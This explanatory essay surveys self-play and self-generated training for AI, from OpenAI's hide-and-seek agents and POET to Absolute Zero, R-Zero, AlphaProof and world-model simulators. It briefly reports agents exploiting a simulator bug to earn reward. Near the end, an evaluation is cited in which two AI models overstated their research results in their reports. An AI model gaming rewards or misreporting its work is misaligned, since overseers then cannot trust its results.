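In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used self-play in a richer environment than Go, which has a fixed board and a fixed set of moves. Teams of one to three simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while seekers got the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

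At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were locking the ramps far away before building their shelters.

The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

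Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, although the researchers had added nothing to the world. The sequence stopped after six stages. Baker and colleagues say that the possible strategies in this world are "inherently bounded" and that agents probably won't get past those six stages unless the world changes. Competition helped the agents discover what they could do with the boxes and ramps, but it couldn't add new kinds of objects.

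The results also depended on how the agents were trained. In runs that used too few examples for each network update, the agents never got as far as locking the ramps, even though the world and rules were the same.

The agents' skills also transferred less well than their behavior suggests. The agents were given five new tests with the same kinds of objects, such as counting hidden boxes or building a shelter around a post. On three of the tests, agents trained in hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents trained in other ways, and on the other two they did no better or slightly worse. The seekers' box-riding also worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding, which is impossible in the real world.

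### Changing the world along with the learner

If agents exhaust the strategies in a fixed world, an obvious next step is to let the world change as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) that competition on a fixed task, such as Go, will never produce a machine that can write poetry or invent mathematics.

POET creates two-dimensional obstacle courses and trains a two-legged walker for each. It makes new courses by altering existing ones, and keeps those that look neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers to learn. It also occasionally tries walkers from one course on another, and replaces a course's current walker if one of them does better.

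These transfers matter because an easier version of a course isn't always the best preparation for it. A walker trained on flat ground might learn a crouching shuffle, which more practice there would only refine. A walker trained on a course with stumps has to stand up to get over them. If it is then moved to the flat course, it may soon be faster than the walker trained only there.

Walkers trained with POET solved courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not learn. Training on gradually harder versions of the courses didn't work either. Since walkers could handle the final environment after the right sequence of other environments, the final environment was not what had limited them. But people had decided that courses would consist of gaps, stumps and rough ground, so POET could vary these endlessly but could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door. A follow-up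 paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says that the original system still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

### Choosing environments by regret

Most possible environments are useless for training, so a system that generates its own needs a way to choose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared three ways of designing mazes. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Rewarding the designer when the learner fails produces mazes whose goal is walled off. Their own method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the designer for *regret*:

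$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second learner}) - U(\text{main learner})$$

*U* is the score a learner gets in the maze, with more points for reaching the goal quickly. The table uses invented scores.

| Maze | Second learner | Main learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both learners solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the second learner solves it, by a long route | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
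| Only the second learner solves it, by a short route | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Choosing mazes by regret excludes those that are impossible and those the main learner has already mastered. Regret is highest for the easiest maze that the main learner still fails, so the mazes get harder as it improves. After training, Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's learner solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and a harder one in 18 percent. Learners trained on the hardest mazes the designer could make solved them in 10 and 0 percent of attempts, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

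Positive regret means that another learner does better in the same environment, so the environment isn't what limits the main learner. Zero regret could mean that there is nothing left to learn, or that both learners fail at something a better one could do. If PAIRED had used two copies of KataGo, regret would probably not have led it to select positions with rings, because both copies would have misjudged them.

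Luck can also inflate estimates of regret. To make their estimates less noisy, Dennis and colleagues subtract the main learner's average score from the second learner's best score over several attempts. Suppose the score depends only on a coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and each learner gets four attempts. The second learner's expected best score is 15/16 and the main learner's expected average is 1/2, so the estimated regret is about 0.44 even though there is nothing to learn. Their mazes contained no such coin flips, but a designer with more freedom could fill an environment with them.

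### Simulators learned from recordings

POET and PAIRED can only rearrange parts that people have programmed. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote in its Genie 2 announcement that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had traditionally held back the training of general agents. Genie is a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change and how actions will affect it. It generates a world from a short description, frame by frame, as someone moves through it.

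Genie 2 could keep a world going for up to 20 seconds. Genie 3, from August 2025, responded in real time and stayed consistent for several minutes. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote talk *Genie 3*, it offers AI agents "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate driving in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version that October, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google's Gemini models steer the simulation and help keep it coherent.

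DeepMind has also tested an early version of its game-playing agent SIMA in Genie 3's worlds. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie wasn't given the agent's goal and only simulated the results of its actions, so it couldn't tailor those results to help the agent succeed. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced a successor that uses Gemini to reason about what to do. After learning from human demonstrations, the new agent can practice by itself while Gemini proposes tasks and scores its attempts. DeepMind has tried this in Genie's worlds too.

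This resembles AlphaGo Zero's loop, which was so reliable because it had a rule for who won and a perfect simulator. Here, a model's judgment replaces the rule, and a prediction replaces the simulator. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the kind of error that results. A visitor to a generated castle might turn a corner, come back and find a tower that wasn't there before. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift.

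### Whether a learned world can teach more than its recordings

Like a model that writes its own training text, a learned simulator can't add new facts about the real world, but an agent can still use it to learn skills that nobody recorded. Suppose the simulator's training recordings show cars braking on wet roads and, separately, children running into dry streets. The simulator could combine the two, and an agent could practice braking for a child on a wet road thousands of times, which it couldn't do by only watching the recordings.

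The value of the practice depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the result of the combination. A car traveling at 15 meters per second needs about 115 meters to stop on slippery ice, where the friction coefficient might be 0.1. If the recordings contain no ice, the simulator might make an icy road look right but give it the friction of a wet one, about 0.4, and the car would stop in about 29 meters. An agent could learn to rely on that shorter distance, and more practice in the simulation would not reveal the mistake.

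More training can make such errors do more harm, because agents tend to find and use any error that earns reward. The seekers in hide-and-seek found one in a hand-written simulator. A learned simulator probably has many more, and they are harder to find and fix because no line of code contains them.

In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky points out that human civilization also taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens were there to teach it. This is a good answer to the claim that learners need a more advanced teacher. But people practiced in the real world, where experience could correct a mistaken belief about how slippery ice is. Agents in a learned simulation need their designers to bring in such corrections from outside it, for example by testing a car on a frozen lake and training the simulator on the results.

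## Language models that set their own problems

A language model can practice on computer programs without the errors of a learned simulator, because running a program shows exactly what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to train a model on problems it wrote itself. As the *proposer*, the model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. As the *solver*, it must work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce the output, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

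The computer checks the answers by running code. It also screens the problems, accepting a program only if it runs without errors, avoids software packages that could do damage, and gives the same output twice. The process started with a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives.

### Why the best problems are hard but solvable

The proposer earns a reward that depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

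$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reason is that when training compares each attempt's score with the group's average, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts score the same. RLVE adjusts the difficulty of its problems for the same reason. The table shows this comparison for eight attempts, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

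| Solve rate | Right attempt minus average | Wrong attempt minus average | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

At a solve rate *s* of 0.5, the solver gets four of eight attempts right, and training favors those four over the wrong ones. The variance of the scores, *s*(1 − *s*), is one measure of how much the solver can learn, and it is highest at 0.5. *Absolute Zero* gives its largest rewards to problems that the solver rarely gets right, while some later systems aim for 0.5. *Absolute Zero* compares attempts with the average over all problems of the same type, but the solver still learns little from problems it always or never solves.

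*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that attempts each problem eight times and discards those with zero or eight successes. This rule will sometimes discard a problem that the solver could have learned from with more attempts, because a solver that succeeds on a problem 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 92 percent of the time.

### What models gained from their own problems

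Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in code. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practiced only on programs. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Larger starting models also gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On the types of problem they practiced, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. All three used the same programming language and rules, so these were not what limited the smallest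 one. But a stronger model writes itself better problems, so the learner and its environment improved together.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes even the code checker. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong. The first copy gets the highest reward when half the answers match the most common one, and the second trains on questions where three to seven of the ten match.

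Three rounds of R-Zero, which trains a model on its own questions, raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. Training the same model on human-labeled problems instead gave 49.0. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by training on the human-labeled problems gave 51.3, so the model learned something from its own questions that it did not learn from the human-labeled ones.

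Later systems extend the method to other kinds of work, but they use more outside input. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching, and the search engine supplies facts that the model may lack. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model that judges answers in fields where no program can check them. This judge relies on ready-made pairs of better and worse answers.

### Why the gains stop

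The score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, partly because the model was trained on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check samples of the questions. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share for which the solver's majority answer was correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. The selection rule makes this worse because it favors questions on which only about half the solver's answers agree, and the majority is more likely to be wrong on those than on questions where nine out of ten agree.

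Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse when 71 percent of its majority answers were correct by a second check, while the larger model was still improving when that figure was 49 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of variety, as in model collapse. When they removed the penalty for near-duplicate questions, the final score was 3.3 points lower.

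Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effects of screening problems and rewarding answers correctly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs it had written, starting from an accuracy of about 14 percent. When they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to about 70 percent, even when each answer was rewarded only for agreeing with the model's other answers. Without the screening, accuracy fell below 1 percent, even when the computer checked every answer.

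The unscreened runs failed in two ways. Solvers that earned rewards for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Solvers with checked answers got programs whose output changed each time they ran, so there was no right answer to learn.

Pu and colleagues conclude that screening determines whether such training is stable, but that may be too strong. They define the proposer's reward as 1 minus the solve rate, even when the solve rate is zero, so programs that are never predicted correctly earn the most. Absolute Zero's rule gives such programs no reward, and Pu and colleagues did not test it.

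Even with strict screening, learning stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems were usable, mainly because so few were at the right level of difficulty. There were still more Python programs to predict, so the limit was what the proposer could generate. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that the real variety of a proposer's questions stops growing early, at about the time solvers stop improving, and that measures based on wording don't detect this.

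### Practice aimed at one hard problem

Giving a proposer a target is one way to keep it from drifting. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

AlphaProof's general training began with human mathematics. A language model translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Bad translations did little harm because Lean can check a proof or disproof of a statement even if it doesn't match the original problem.

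When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it generates variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and trains on them for days. Similarly, someone trying to prove an inequality for any number of variables might start with two. The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved in two sets it hadn't trained on. The computation listed is per problem, on one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computation | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate) |
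|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after practicing for two to three days on variants of each one. The three included the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

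The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from computation. Increasing search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 and 11.5 percentage points. If search had kept improving at that rate, it would have reached about 56 and 53 percent with another thousandfold increase, not far below the results of practice. Hubert and colleagues say that practice often solved problems that more search could not, but they report no search longer than 12 hours.

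Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 3,323 Lean theorems, most of them from school and undergraduate mathematics. For each theorem the prover hadn't solved, a second copy of the model, the proposer, wrote an easier, related one. A third copy, the guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The method solved more theorems than either ordinary reinforcement learning or repeated attempts by the untrained prover. It eventually solved almost 10 percent of the roughly 1,350 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unsolved, though with twice as many attempts.

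They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Without the guide, over 80 percent of the invented theorems came to have conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Many were at a suitable level of difficulty but didn't help with the targets. The estimated final solve rate fell only from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, however.
- Without the guide or the targets, the proposer still wrote plenty of theorems that were hard but solvable, yet the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
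- With a proposer that never changed, as in AlphaProof, the solver soon learned everything it had to offer.

A problem can therefore be learnable without being useful. The untargeted proposer's theorems made the environment bigger and gave the solver plenty to practice on, but what the solver learned from them didn't carry over to other problems.

Bailey and colleagues also report that their small prover overtook a version with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favors the small prover, because it had more than a thousand attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, while the large one had four attempts at each.

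*CompassPlay* (2026) measures usefulness more directly. It rewards the proposer when training on a new problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. For coding, people have to supply the reference problems and their solutions, which makes the method less independent of human data.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

All these gains might come from abilities that the base model already had, with reinforcement learning only making them easier to draw out. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, then

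$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90 percent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With a single attempt per problem, the base model averages 11 percent and the trained model 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model still solves only A.

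Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

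Lucky guesses could explain some of this. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses will include it 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

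They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve, and that learning from a stronger model's solutions can take a model past that limit. Their results support this well for the models they tested, but the main mathematics models had trained on two fairly small sets of school and competition problems.

Researchers at Nvidia soon replied with a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the trained model did no better, or did worse, when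 both were given many attempts.

These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce, so short training on problems the base model sometimes solves will mostly make those successes more frequent. With longer training on varied problems, the model can use a skill learned on one problem to solve a harder one for the first time, and training can then reinforce that success.

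Making successes more frequent can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model completes each step 20 percent of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the task about 35 percent of the time. For practical purposes, only the trained model can do the task, even though the untrained model could already complete each step some of the time.

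Recent work mostly favors the view that reinforcement learning can add ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes that position in its title, an almost word-for-word reply to Yue and colleagues. The theorem-proving experiment is a more direct test, because the prover without the experiment's training solved fewer theorems than the trained one, even with a very large number of attempts at each. But that prover had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that training can extend a model's range, but not how much a base model could solve on its own.

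### Mathematics that nobody had written down

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled questions whose answers were not in any human text. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published its models' proof, with a version in Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled that one in three dimensions only the year before.

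The other was the invariant subspace problem. An operator transforms vectors, and an invariant subspace is a set of vectors that the operator never moves anything out of. A rotation in ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample.

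Little is public about the training behind these results. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, that researchers at the company confirmed it, and that proof checkers accepted a formal version. It doesn't cover what the model had practiced on. Pachocki's figures show that OpenAI's base models had also improved, so outsiders can't tell whether, or how much, self-generated problems contributed.

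The proofs still rule out one version of the environmental limit, in which a model trained on human text can know only what people have written. Both answers already followed from accepted rules, as perfect play in Go does, so finding them took computation rather than new facts. The human text also mattered a great deal. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, and a model that had never read any analysis would have had much more to work out.

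### Go, mathematics and the physical world

The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't carry over to the real world. In Go, self-play supplies practically unlimited data, so only the size of the model limits skill. The real world offers no such supply, because it wasn't designed by people, as game simulators are. Anything new therefore takes trial and error. The essay notes that even Einstein didn't think of putting wheels on a suitcase, and argues that a superintelligence would have to fail, probably in public, before it could succeed.

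The distinction is real, but the essay draws it in the wrong place. A better division is between questions that computation can answer and questions that need an observation. Mathematics isn't a game with a fixed board, yet a model can use a proof checker to test as many attempts as its computing power allows. Unlimited practice also isn't enough on its own, as KataGo's blind spots show.

The second kind always requires some observation, but the amount depends on the learner. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples carries an infection, and a test can detect it in a mixture of samples. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half the samples, testing the mixture, and then repeatedly halving the group that contains the infected one takes at most ten. Each yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one sample out of 1,000 takes almost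 ten bits, so no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests.

The environment does set a limit here, since even an infinitely intelligent laboratory would need ten tests. But that limit only holds back a learner that already chooses its tests perfectly. A learner that checks samples one by one uses about 50 times as many tests as necessary, and better reasoning would help it far more than more blood. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that intelligence is related to how fast one learns.

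David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accept that agents need data but are more optimistic about getting it. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that models have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They think agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results, with rewards based on measurements in the world, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

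AlphaProof shows that experience can replace human examples when a computer can check the results, which is the easiest case. It provides little evidence about learning from signals such as heart rates. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even a drug designed with AI still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and that this could slow AI's self-improvement.

The method is also hard to apply outside software, because comparing eight attempts at the same problem requires eight identical starting points. A computer can reset a program each time, but a doctor can't treat the same patient in eight different ways and compare the results. Li and colleagues add that real-world practice is often too expensive, dangerous or intrusive, and that mistakes have serious consequences because nobody can restore the original situation.

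The time needed for each check makes an enormous difference. The times in this table are only illustrative.

| Field | Check | Time per check | Checks in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | 10 seconds | 3 million |
| Methods for training AI | Train a model and test it | 1 day | 365 |
| New drugs | Clinical trial | 5 years | 0.2 |

A company can run checks in parallel, so more computers would speed up the checks in the first two rows but wouldn't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner.

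### When the check is an experiment

AI research falls in the middle, since its experiments run on computers but take much longer than checking a proof. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

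The cost of experiments probably explains part of the contrast with mathematics. A model that could run three million training experiments would discover more than a model limited to a few hundred. In mathematics, a proof checker would also have rejected the overstated claims immediately. But a lack of information can't be the only obstacle, because two newer models that already knew about the human method did better and still didn't fully solve the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar weakness. Its agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

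The human method also shows that the field contained a better result than the models found. Its inventors may have had more experiments, more time or more unpublished experience than the models, so the comparison doesn't show that they were better learners. A fair test would give people and models the same number of experiments, the same amount of time and the same background reading. If people still did better, the models would be limited by how they choose and interpret experiments, and making experiments easier to run would only partly make up for that.
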